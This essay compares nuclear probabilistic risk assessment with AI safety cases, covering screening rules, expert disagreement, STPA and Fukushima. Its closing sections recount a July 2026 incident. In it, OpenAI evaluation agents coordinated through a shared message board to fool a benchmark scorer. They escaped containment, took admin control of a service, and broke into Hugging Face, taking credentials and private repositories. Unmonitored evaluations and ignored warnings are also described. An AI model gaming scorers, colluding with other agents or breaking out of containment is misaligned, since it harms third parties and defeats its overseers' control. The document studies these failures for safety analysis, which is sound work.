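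Other plans could increase what the safeguards share. OpenAI says leaving most security work to models will let monitoring, alignment and security keep pace with more capable models. If closely related models did all three jobs, one blind spot could weaken all three. The rule on a single compromise would not prevent this, because it covers network access and sets no similar requirement for the monitors.

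The model reached the internet in September, a month after the post. To judge whether the rule failed or did not cover the model's environment, a reviewer would need to know how many barriers the model passed and whether one weakness defeated them all.

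## Can AI scenarios be screened by probability?

Reactor analysts can compare a scenario's estimated frequency with a cut-off because plant records, physical models and expert judgement give them evidence for most of the numbers in the estimate.

A new AI model has no operating history from which to estimate how often it will fail. Its developer may replace it within months, and the next model may fail in different ways. Nobody can divide a model into parts and look up how often each part fails, as engineers can with the lines and transformers of a power grid. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) compares assessing AI risk to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

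Attackers also adapt, so a safeguard against them has no fixed failure rate. Suppose tests in January show that a filter lets through one in 1,000 harmful requests. In February somebody publishes a technique that gets past the filter half the time, and soon a tenth of harmful requests use it. The unchanged filter now lets through 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 5%, of harmful requests, which is about 50 times the January rate.

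A developer can measure some of the numbers in an AI scenario, such as how quickly a monitor raises an alarm or how much data a network connection can carry. But if one factor in the scenario's probability could be anywhere from 0.001% to 10%, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, however well the developer has measured the rest.

### Estimates in powers of ten

Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted PRA to cope with this by asking assessors to estimate only the order of magnitude of each probability. Their method, PRA for AI, comes with a spreadsheet, which was an early version still in user testing when they described it.

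A team first records what the system is, where people will use it, what safeguards it has and what period the assessment covers. The team then works through a list of the system's features in four categories: capabilities, specialist knowledge, affordances (the access, tools and settings through which the system acts) and the parts of society or nature that it could harm.

For each feature, the team holds everything else fixed, supposes that this feature reaches its highest plausible level, and asks what harm would become possible. If an agent schedules repairs for a power company and is allowed to switch off local lines, the team might suppose that the company extends this permission to the whole network. It would consider harm from incompetence, such as misreading a work order, and from competence, such as meeting repair targets by cutting off customers. The team also works backwards from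 harms, asking what could lead to a regional blackout.

This produces more pathways than anyone can analyse, so the team has to choose among them. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to first estimate roughly how severe each harm could be, using comparable cases and prominent threat models, and to prioritise the worst.

The team then writes each chosen pathway as a chain of events and places the outcome in one of six bands of severity and one of nine bands of likelihood. The likelihood bands run from better than one in ten to less than one in a trillion. To find the right band, the team estimates each step on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. For the power company, the chance within a year might be:

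1 in 10 (the company extends the permission) × 1 in 100 (the agent then wrongly disconnects a main line) × 1 in 10 (this causes a regional blackout) = 1 in 10,000

Test results can help estimate the probability of a step in a scenario, but they are rarely enough on their own. If red-teamers got past a filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor has to judge how closely the test conditions resembled real use before relying on that figure.

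Team members make their estimates separately. If the estimates differ widely, the members compare their reasons and revise their estimates, and the team keeps the highest estimate that still seems well justified. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

A reactor cut-off removes scenarios that are rare, whereas this method removes those that seem mild, before anyone has estimated their likelihood. A low probability estimate therefore can't screen out a rare catastrophe. But the team judges severity when it knows least about the scenario, and prominent threat models will bias it towards familiar dangers, a habit that Wisakanto and colleagues want to correct.

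A reactor PRA adds up the risks from its scenarios, but the main summary in PRA for AI reports the highest risk level in each group. If a system has 40 separate scenarios that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.4%, but the summary would show the same level as it would for one such scenario. A second table counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice that there are 40.

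The best argument for the method is that assessors must write down their evidence, their assumptions and their reason for moving on from each feature. A reviewer can then dispute the 1 in 100 without repeating the assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that another team might not reach the same numbers, and that assessors with the wrong incentives could badly distort them, but argue that a reasoned order of magnitude is still a better basis for a decision than an unexamined view that something is "plausible". That seems right for comparing risks and deciding which safeguard to improve. Screening needs more accurate estimates, because an error of one or two bands can remove a scenario from the analysis.

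### How much experts disagree

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list the obstacles to better estimates. The first is that risk models for AI include only some of the possible scenarios, so many of them give only a lower bound on the total risk. Nobody has objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Suppose the risks from a developer's scenarios add up to 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year and the limit is 10⁻⁶. The system meets the limit only if those scenarios account for at least 40% of the true risk, and the developer has no way to show that they do.

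Most current risk models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI model that is good at one step of a cyberattack is probably good at the others too. Modelling these links is laborious because five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45. Most risk models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

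No one can check the estimates against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models on different assumptions and looking for conclusions that hold in all of them. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but the same answer to which of three safeguards would prevent the most. A shared result like this helps in choosing safeguards, but it can't show that a scenario is below a cut-off.

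Where data are missing, analysts rely on expert judgement, and experts disagree. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) exchanged arguments for months. Afterwards, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

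People can still disagree widely about a scenario's probability after breaking it into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided one scenario, in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070, into six steps. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Reviewers of the argument gave totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Moderate disagreements about individual steps can multiply into a large disagreement about the total. If one person's probability is three times the other's at each of six steps, their totals differ by a factor of 729.

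These forecasts concern the fate of humanity over decades, while a typical scenario in a safety case is much narrower. Experts may well agree more closely on whether a particular agent will leak a password next year. But Jackson and colleagues report that groups of experts also diverge on the cyber risks they would like to model, and that few people understand both the danger and AI. Some researchers use language models as substitute experts. This is cheaper but circular, since the estimates come from the same kind of system being assessed.

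### When the estimate straddles the cut-off

Suppose a developer's cut-off is 10⁻⁶ a year and its best estimate for a scenario is 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10⁻⁸, a twentieth of the cut-off, to 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the cut-off. The developer therefore cannot tell from the estimate which side of the cut-off the scenario falls on. The same problem arises for every best estimate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵.

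Reactor analysts also work with ranges like this, and they usually compare the mean with the limit instead of the middle estimate. The mean is higher because errors on the high side are larger in absolute terms. If a tenfold range on either side covers 90% of the probability, and the uncertainty follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 2.7 times the middle estimate. Here that gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, so the developer would keep the scenario. With a hundredfold range on either side, the mean would be about 50 times the middle estimate, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

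Using the mean therefore makes a scenario harder to drop when the developer knows less about it, which is sensible. But the result depends on the assumed shape of the curve, especially its upper end, and nobody has the data to choose that shape for an AI scenario.

A simpler rule is to keep a scenario unless the developer can show that even the top of its credible probability range falls below the cut-off. With a tenfold uncertainty, the best estimate would have to be below 10⁻⁷. The developer, who already bears the burden of proof for the safety case as a whole, would also bear it for leaving a scenario out. The rule also fits the view of Wisakanto and colleagues that poor data should make people more cautious when the possible harm is catastrophic.

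The drawback is extra work. For example, 200 scenarios might have best estimates spread evenly from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻³ a year, with 25 in each power of ten, and each might take two weeks to analyse in detail.

| Uncertainty on either side | Drop the scenario if the best estimate is below | Scenarios kept | Weeks of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁶ | 75 | 150 |
| Tenfold | 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 200 |
| Hundredfold | 10⁻⁸ | 125 | 250 |
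| Thousandfold | 10⁻⁹ | 150 | 300 |

A developer with a thousandfold uncertainty would have to do twice as much analysis as one with perfect knowledge. The extra work matters even for a company that spends billions on computers, because few people can do it and analysing 75 unlikely scenarios would take their time away from the most dangerous ones. But every tenfold reduction in uncertainty would save 50 weeks of analysis, which gives the developer a reason to gather evidence. It would gain nothing from more evidence if it could screen by its best estimate alone.

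The rule also needs a limit, because people can always imagine another scenario and nobody can disprove them all. Feakins and colleagues point out that if human extinction counts as an infinite harm, even a negligible chance of it is an infinite risk. They turn to the British ALARP principle, which requires the owner of a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". The owner may stop when the burden of reducing the risk further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

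ALARP limits spending on safeguards, but it still requires an estimate of the scenario's probability. Suppose a scenario has a 10⁻⁷ chance of happening each year and would kill a million people, which is 0.1 expected deaths a year. If a government values preventing one death at £2 million, removing the scenario is worth £200,000 a year. If the probability could be ten times higher or lower, the value is between £20,000 and £2 million a year, and the owner of the risk could justify or reject a safeguard costing £500,000 a year by choosing a figure within that range.

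### Designing against a chosen attacker

A nuclear plant's owner can plan its security without estimating how likely an attack is. The government describes an attacker, called the design basis threat, and the owner must show that the plant's defences would stop that attacker. The American version includes well-trained people with automatic weapons, possible help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, but the exact numbers are secret. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests each plant's guards with a mock attack at least once every three years.

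An AI developer could define a threat in the same way. For misuse, it might assume an attack by five experienced engineers with $1 million, six months and a full description of the safeguards. For possible misalignment, it could assume that the model is trying to get past the safeguards and let a red team choose the model's strategy. AI control researchers already run tests like this. If the defences hold, this one bounding case covers many weaker attackers, and a reviewer can check the result without knowing how many such attackers exist.

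Who chooses the attacker therefore matters a great deal. The NRC requires plants to defend only against attackers that a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat, and leaves attacks by enemy states to the government. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the way the NRC revised this threat after the September 2001 attacks created the appearance of industry influence. An AI developer that chose its own attacker would have an even clearer conflict of interest. It would also need to say who deals with stronger attackers, since there may be no government force to stop them.

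Bloomfield and Rushby found a similar weakness in the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The commitments seem to be based on worst cases involving hostile users, hazardous applications and catastrophic results, but the companies do not explain why they chose these cases. Researchers who start from healthcare, law or education identify very different dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby want an open and systematic assessment of a wide range of uses before anyone settles on a list of scenarios.

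An analysis of a strong attacker may also fail to cover a weak one. Defences that stop five outside engineers may do nothing about a careless employee with full access, just as a plant that survives a large pipe break may be vulnerable to a small one. The developer would need to analyse several threats, including at least one insider and one accident with no attacker.

The number of attackers matters more for AI than for a nuclear plant, which few people ever attack. If the safeguards on a public model stop the team chosen as the threat 99 times in 100, and 500 such teams try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. That team can then publish its method. The threat definition for a public model should therefore include how many attempts the safeguards have to withstand. Setting that number still requires estimating how often people will attack,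 but this is easier than estimating how often a catastrophe will happen.

### Looking for hazards before ranking them

Probabilities and chosen attackers help only with scenarios that somebody has thought of. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that the system met its specification. They trace the failures to the earlier task of ensuring that the safety requirements covered every hazard, and they count hazard analysis among the most difficult and failure-prone parts of safety engineering.

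Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that developers and researchers name hazards in AI safety cases, but that their approach is inconsistent and too loosely connected to a full risk assessment. Some definitions count only catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a flaw such as goal misspecification, where developers give a model the wrong goal by mistake, would then become a hazard only when the damage reaches billions, or only when the model is also scheming, and who decides.

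The definition of a failure scenario matters for screening because the same flaw can cause both small and large harms. If an agent deletes a few customer records because its goal was badly stated, a definition limited to catastrophes would exclude the incident. But a more capable agent with the same flaw and wider access might delete a hospital's records. An analyst who started from the flaw would consider both cases.

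Their own worked case starts from the goal that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under this goal they list two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and the ability to help with CBRN weapons. For each event they argue that controls work during development, at deployment and afterwards, and they support each part with evidence. In a shorter example about weapons, they reason that developers cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so developers train the model to refuse and then add further training to reduce the remaining risk. Someone in the company must then explicitly accept whatever risk is left, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users.

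The worked case shows clearly how evidence from a system's whole life can support a claim, but it gives much less help with choosing scenarios. Feakins and colleagues say their two events are among many, and the example includes no argument that a list of events is complete enough.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that could help to build such a list. He notes that AI companies' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. STPA was developed by Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 programming experiment with John Knight. Its users treat an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as intended, and they do not begin with broken components or probabilities.

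The analysts first list the losses that they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands going one way and the information coming back. Next they take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. For a command to pause an AI agent, the possibilities might be:

- nobody gives the command when the agent is copying confidential files;
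- the command itself causes harm, because it stops the agent halfway through a repair;
- the command comes too late;
- the pause ends before staff have found out what happened.

Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe command might be given. At Three Mile Island, for example, the unsafe command was the crew's order to cut back the emergency pumps, and one of its causes was a misleading gauge.

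Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for a possibly untrustworthy agent that does research inside an AI company. He concluded that the method can identify causes that less structured approaches may miss. Some of the unsafe commands he examined involve the people and software around the agent, such as a team that delays a shutdown. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one demonstration, in which he took the list of hazards as given and traced only a few of the unsafe commands to their causes. For a stronger test, several teams could analyse the same system, half of them using STPA, and compare their findings.

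The workload also grows more slowly than it would if analysts listed every sequence. Mylius's analysis has at least 24 commands, so if each command can go wrong in four ways, there are at least 96 questions. Each additional command adds four questions, whereas each additional safeguard in an event tree doubles the number of sequences. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Catching these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

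However, STPA does not include a way to choose which findings to leave out. Each question can have several answers, and each answer several causes, so analysing a large system may produce hundreds of scenarios. Mylius suggests starting with the most serious losses, which again means screening by severity. A developer could also drop a finding by changing the design so that the command can no longer do harm. If the agent in the example can reach only test data, a late pause can't expose confidential files, and the developer can show this without estimating how often pauses come late.

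## Have excluded scenarios happened?

An analyst who drops a scenario from a safety case is predicting that it will not matter. Accidents tested such predictions in March 2011, at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Investigators have published enough about both to show which assumptions failed and what people knew beforehand.

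### The flood at Fukushima

The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), designed it for a tsunami 3.1 metres high, based on a wave that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. By 2009 TEPCO had increased its estimate to 6.1 metres and made small improvements, such as raising some pump motors.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The running reactors shut down, and the emergency generators started. About 50 minutes later the sea rose to 14 or 15 metres and flooded the buildings of reactors 1 to 4, which stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. The flood left only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators working. TEPCO had installed three air-cooled generators, which could run without seawater pumps, but the flood ruined the switchgear that two of them depended on. Three reactor cores melted over the next three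 days.

Under a 1990 Japanese design guideline, designers did not need to consider a long loss of all alternating-current (AC) power, because they could expect the transmission lines or emergency generators to be repaired. In practice, they planned for losses of 30 minutes or less. The batteries for instruments and valves were rated for about eight hours, and the flood disabled many of them too.

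| Kind of assumption | What planners assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | A wave above 6.1 metres was too unlikely to design for | The water reached 14 to 15 metres |
| Time | A loss of all AC power would be short | Reactors 1 and 2 had no outside power for nine days, and others for longer |
| Human action | Workers could repair the lines or the generators | Debris, darkness, aftershocks and radiation held them up |
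| Independence | A reactor in trouble could borrow power from its neighbour | One flood left five of the six reactors with no AC power of their own |

The last three assumptions were reasonable for a plant that had lost power in a storm, but all three depended on the site staying dry.

TEPCO had evidence against the first assumption. In 2002 a Japanese government body for earthquake research estimated a 20% chance of a large tsunami-producing earthquake within 30 years somewhere along the trench off the north-east coast, and about a 6% chance on any particular stretch. A 6% chance in 30 years is about 2 × 10⁻³ a year, or 20 times the frequency at which ONR's principles include a natural hazard in the design basis. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers modelled an earthquake of this kind off Fukushima and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident notes that this result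 was similar to the 2011 flood. TEPCO asked for further study and added no protection while it waited.

The guideline on power losses had an even weaker basis. In 2012, a commission of the Japanese parliament reported that the country's Nuclear Safety Commission had reviewed the question in the early 1990s and had asked the power companies to write the justification for leaving out long blackouts. The parliamentary commission called the accident "manmade". Since 1988, an American rule had required nuclear plants to show they could cope with a blackout, commonly for four or eight hours. Coping for that long would not have been enough at Fukushima, but such a rule would have forced TEPCO to analyse the scenario.

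### What regulators changed

After the accident, regulators on three continents told plant owners to assume the loss of power instead of estimating its probability. The European Union's stress tests of 2011 and 2012 required owners to assume that their lines of defence failed one after another, however unlikely that was, and to report when the fuel would be damaged. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for an indefinite loss of AC power at every reactor on a site at once. The plants had to cope first with installed equipment, then with portable pumps and generators, and finally with supplies from elsewhere.

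Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, and new requirements took effect in July 2013. Owners must now design for a tsunami larger than any on record at the site, and the rules apply to existing plants as well as new ones.

Frequency estimates still matter, because the portable equipment has to survive whatever caused the blackout, and somebody has to decide how large a flood it must withstand. In 2019 the NRC's commissioners voted three to two against a general requirement to protect this equipment from the larger floods and earthquakes that owners had calculated since 2011, and left the matter to reviews of individual sites.

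### Predicted and actual core damage

The accident record gives a rough check on PRA as a whole. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The world's commercial reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so that rate implies one core melt. The actual number depends on which accidents count as core melts.

| What the analyst counts | Number | Average interval in reactor-years |
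|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a large release (Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 2 | 10,000 |
| Accidents with severe core damage (those two and Three Mile Island) | 3 | 6,700 |
| Reactors with severe core damage (three of them at Fukushima) | 5 | 4,000 |
| The same, with two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France | 7 | 2,900 |

If the true average were one event, chance alone would produce three or more about 8% of the time, so seeing three is some evidence against that average, but not strong evidence. Chance would produce five or more only 0.4% of the time, but that figure assumes the three reactors at Fukushima were independent, and they clearly were not. Counting accidents is therefore the fairer test of how often accidents begin, although core damage frequency is defined per reactor, so counting reactors gives a better average for it.

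Critics of PRA think the accident record shows that its estimates are too low. The physicist Suvrat Raju argued in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) that the record rules out the industry's figures with high confidence. Newer estimates are often near 10⁻⁵ a year or lower. At 10⁻⁵, the chance of three or more accidents so far would be about 0.1%.

Defenders answer that the Reactor Safety Study examined two American plants, whereas Chernobyl was a Soviet design that no Western country would have licensed. American reactors have had one core-damage accident in about 5,000 reactor-years. One event gives a 95% range for the true rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ per reactor-year, so the American record is compatible with almost any estimate. Owners have since fixed the weaknesses that caused each accident, as defenders also point out, but an analyst who drops an accident for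 this reason should also drop the reactor-years before the repair. There has been no core damage in the roughly 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima, which implies with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

In one clear success for PRA, the Reactor Safety Study identified small leaks and operator errors as large contributors to risk four years before both occurred at Three Mile Island. But many published core damage frequencies covered only failures that begin inside the plant, and people often quoted them as the plant's total risk. Core damage from a tsunami shows that these estimates were never the total, but it doesn't refute them, because they left tsunamis out.

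### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It switched off some safeguards so that the scores would show the models' full ability, and ran the models in test environments with no direct internet access. Many of the benchmark's 898 tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of them.

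On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. One agent with an impossible task left a message on a shared internal service where other agents could find it, and more than 50 had joined in within hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had gone on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. (OpenAI's report gave no count, but the company told reporters that METR's figure was accurate, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).)

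METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had found a way to produce the answers within hours, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents that came across the messages recognised the plan as wrong and refused to join.

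The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys for its production systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation he worked on with METR.

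Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned of its own role only on 20 July, 12 days after its agents had reached the internet. It found out through a 19 July alert about later activity against its own systems.

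### What the monitors covered

Before the incident, OpenAI's monitors covered many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and a "significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The monitors did not cover the ExploitGym evaluations.

OpenAI's technical report attributes the gap in monitoring to the company's earlier focus on coding use rather than research workloads. OpenAI's reason for switching off other safeguards does not explain the gap. A filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking ability, but a monitor that only observes and alerts staff would not change the score. The extra computing required may have been a factor, though OpenAI has not said so. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports OpenAI's estimate that its expanded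 system adds 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. OpenAI now requires monitoring for evaluations of this kind, so there was evidently no technical obstacle.

OpenAI probably trusted the test environment's containment and therefore saw less need to monitor activity inside it. If so, monitoring was not in place as a second safeguard in case containment failed.

The monitors' earlier record may have been reassuring. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI said in March 2026 it had monitored tens of millions of coding sessions over five months without one alert at the highest level of severity. For ten million sessions, that would imply with 95% confidence a rate below about three alerts in ten million sessions. In the July evaluations, more than 1% of the agents joined the message board, even if OpenAI launched as many as 100,000. The two figures differ by a factor of about 40,000,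 although they do not measure quite the same thing, because OpenAI reserved its highest level for behaviour like coherent scheming. The setting accounts for some of the difference. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when given the instructions and supporting software from its public products.

METR, an outside organisation, had considered a related scenario before the incident. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make it robust against determined attempts to stop it. It expected that to change substantially within months. The July agents were not quite a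 rogue deployment, since OpenAI had started them itself, but for several days they pursued a project that nobody at the company knew about.

### Breaches at other developers

Companies other than OpenAI have had incidents too. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that, according to Anthropic, three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package that one of the models published ran on 15 systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had also documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, though most such incidents need not involve a break-in.

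OpenAI's agents defeated barriers that were in place, whereas in a misconfigured test, a barrier that the evaluators are counting on is missing from the start. A reactor PRA includes the chance that a safeguard is already out of service when the accident begins. This happened at Three Mile Island, where two valves on the backup water supply had been left closed and the crew took eight minutes to find out. A safety case for AI testing that assumed a correctly configured environment would leave out all of the Anthropic breaches.

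### Unlisted, dropped or ignored?

OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. On this account, nobody had listed the scenario because nobody could reasonably have thought of it. The scale does seem to have been new, since OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

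The three conditions were far from independent. The benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and an agent that never gives up is most likely to look for another way when its task can't be done. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The conditions had already occurred together in May, when agents stuck on blocked tasks during training left one another messages and reached the internet.

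OpenAI had certainly listed part of the scenario. Its network controls were meant to prevent unauthorised outgoing traffic and connections to prohibited destinations, which describes the first half of the incident. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness according to its understanding of the threat at the time. Its reports describe the missing monitors as the result of a habit of concentrating on something else, not of a decision to leave evaluations out. They also don't mention a recorded reason for the omission, which reactor designers must give for everything they leave out.

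The evidence that people overlooked or ignored warnings is stronger.

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
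- **5 July:** after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes it knew about.
- **7 July:** OpenAI restarted the evaluations.

OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some of these early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report, published the same day, it wrote that they "could have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described them as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

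Two employees had also complained to top executives by email months earlier that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw the messages, so this is good evidence that someone had pointed out the gap in monitoring. It does not show that the employees had foreseen agents working together or attacking another company.

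Barkett and colleagues would call this the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation gets used to a warning sign because no disaster has followed it yet. Their main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the rubber seals of its booster rockets, and managers took each safe return as evidence that the erosion was tolerable. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers argued that the cold could make the seals fail. By then they had to prove the launch unsafe, and their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight.

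Two of the mechanisms that Barkett and colleagues describe fit OpenAI well. One is pressure to release on schedule, if The New York Times is right. The other is what they call structural secrecy, in which information within an organisation does not reach the people who could use it. The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know that it existed or how much the communication between agents mattered, so they treated a breach of containment as a fault in one service and repaired it. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how such drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. They studied only organisations that failed, and many others may have had the same habits without failing.

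Nobody independent has examined the missed signals. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal scope as starting on 26 June, though nearly all the records it reviewed were from 7 July or later. Greenblatt notes that the agreement also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. Most public information about the signals comes from OpenAI and leaked emails.

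Of the three explanations, the ignored warning best explains what happened after 27 June. The missing monitors look like an exclusion that nobody consciously made. Only the size and organisation of the attack seem to have been on nobody's list, and OpenAI could have stopped the run without foreseeing either.

### The argument from hindsight

Any exclusion looks careless once the excluded scenario has happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an episode ended judge that ending to have been more likely than people who don't know do, and that they are mostly unaware of this effect. Investigators also work backwards from the accident, so they find the one memo that correctly warned of it without going through the hundreds about dangers that never materialised.

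Excluded scenarios will also sometimes happen even when the screening was sound. Suppose 400 reactors each have 100 excluded scenarios, each with a correctly estimated frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year. An excluded scenario will then occur somewhere in the industry about once every 25 years (400 × 100 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.04 a year). The owner will have left that scenario out of the analysis without anyone having made a mistake.

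So the occurrence of an excluded scenario is weak evidence of bad screening. A better test is whether the exclusion was defensible given what people knew at the time. In TEPCO's defence, seismologists disagreed about the 2002 estimate, and almost none expected an earthquake as large as the one in 2011. But the owner of the Tokai plant, farther down the same coast, faced similar uncertainty and still raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. In 2011 the wave there reached about 5.4 metres, and two of the plant's three emergency generators kept running. TEPCO's own estimate also put the danger well above any normal cut-off, and the company could have protected some generators without waiting for the seismologists to agree.

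How far OpenAI can be blamed depends on the date. Before late May, it would be hard to blame anyone for not predicting that isolated agents would find one another. There is also an excuse for the decision of 27 June, because agents in ExploitGym are told to attack software, and responders must often see activity that looks like a real attack but is part of the test. The strength of that excuse depends on how many similar alerts had been false alarms, which OpenAI has not published. By 5 July, however, OpenAI had direct evidence that agents in this evaluation had taken over a service outside their task. It restarted the evaluations two days later without the monitors, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.
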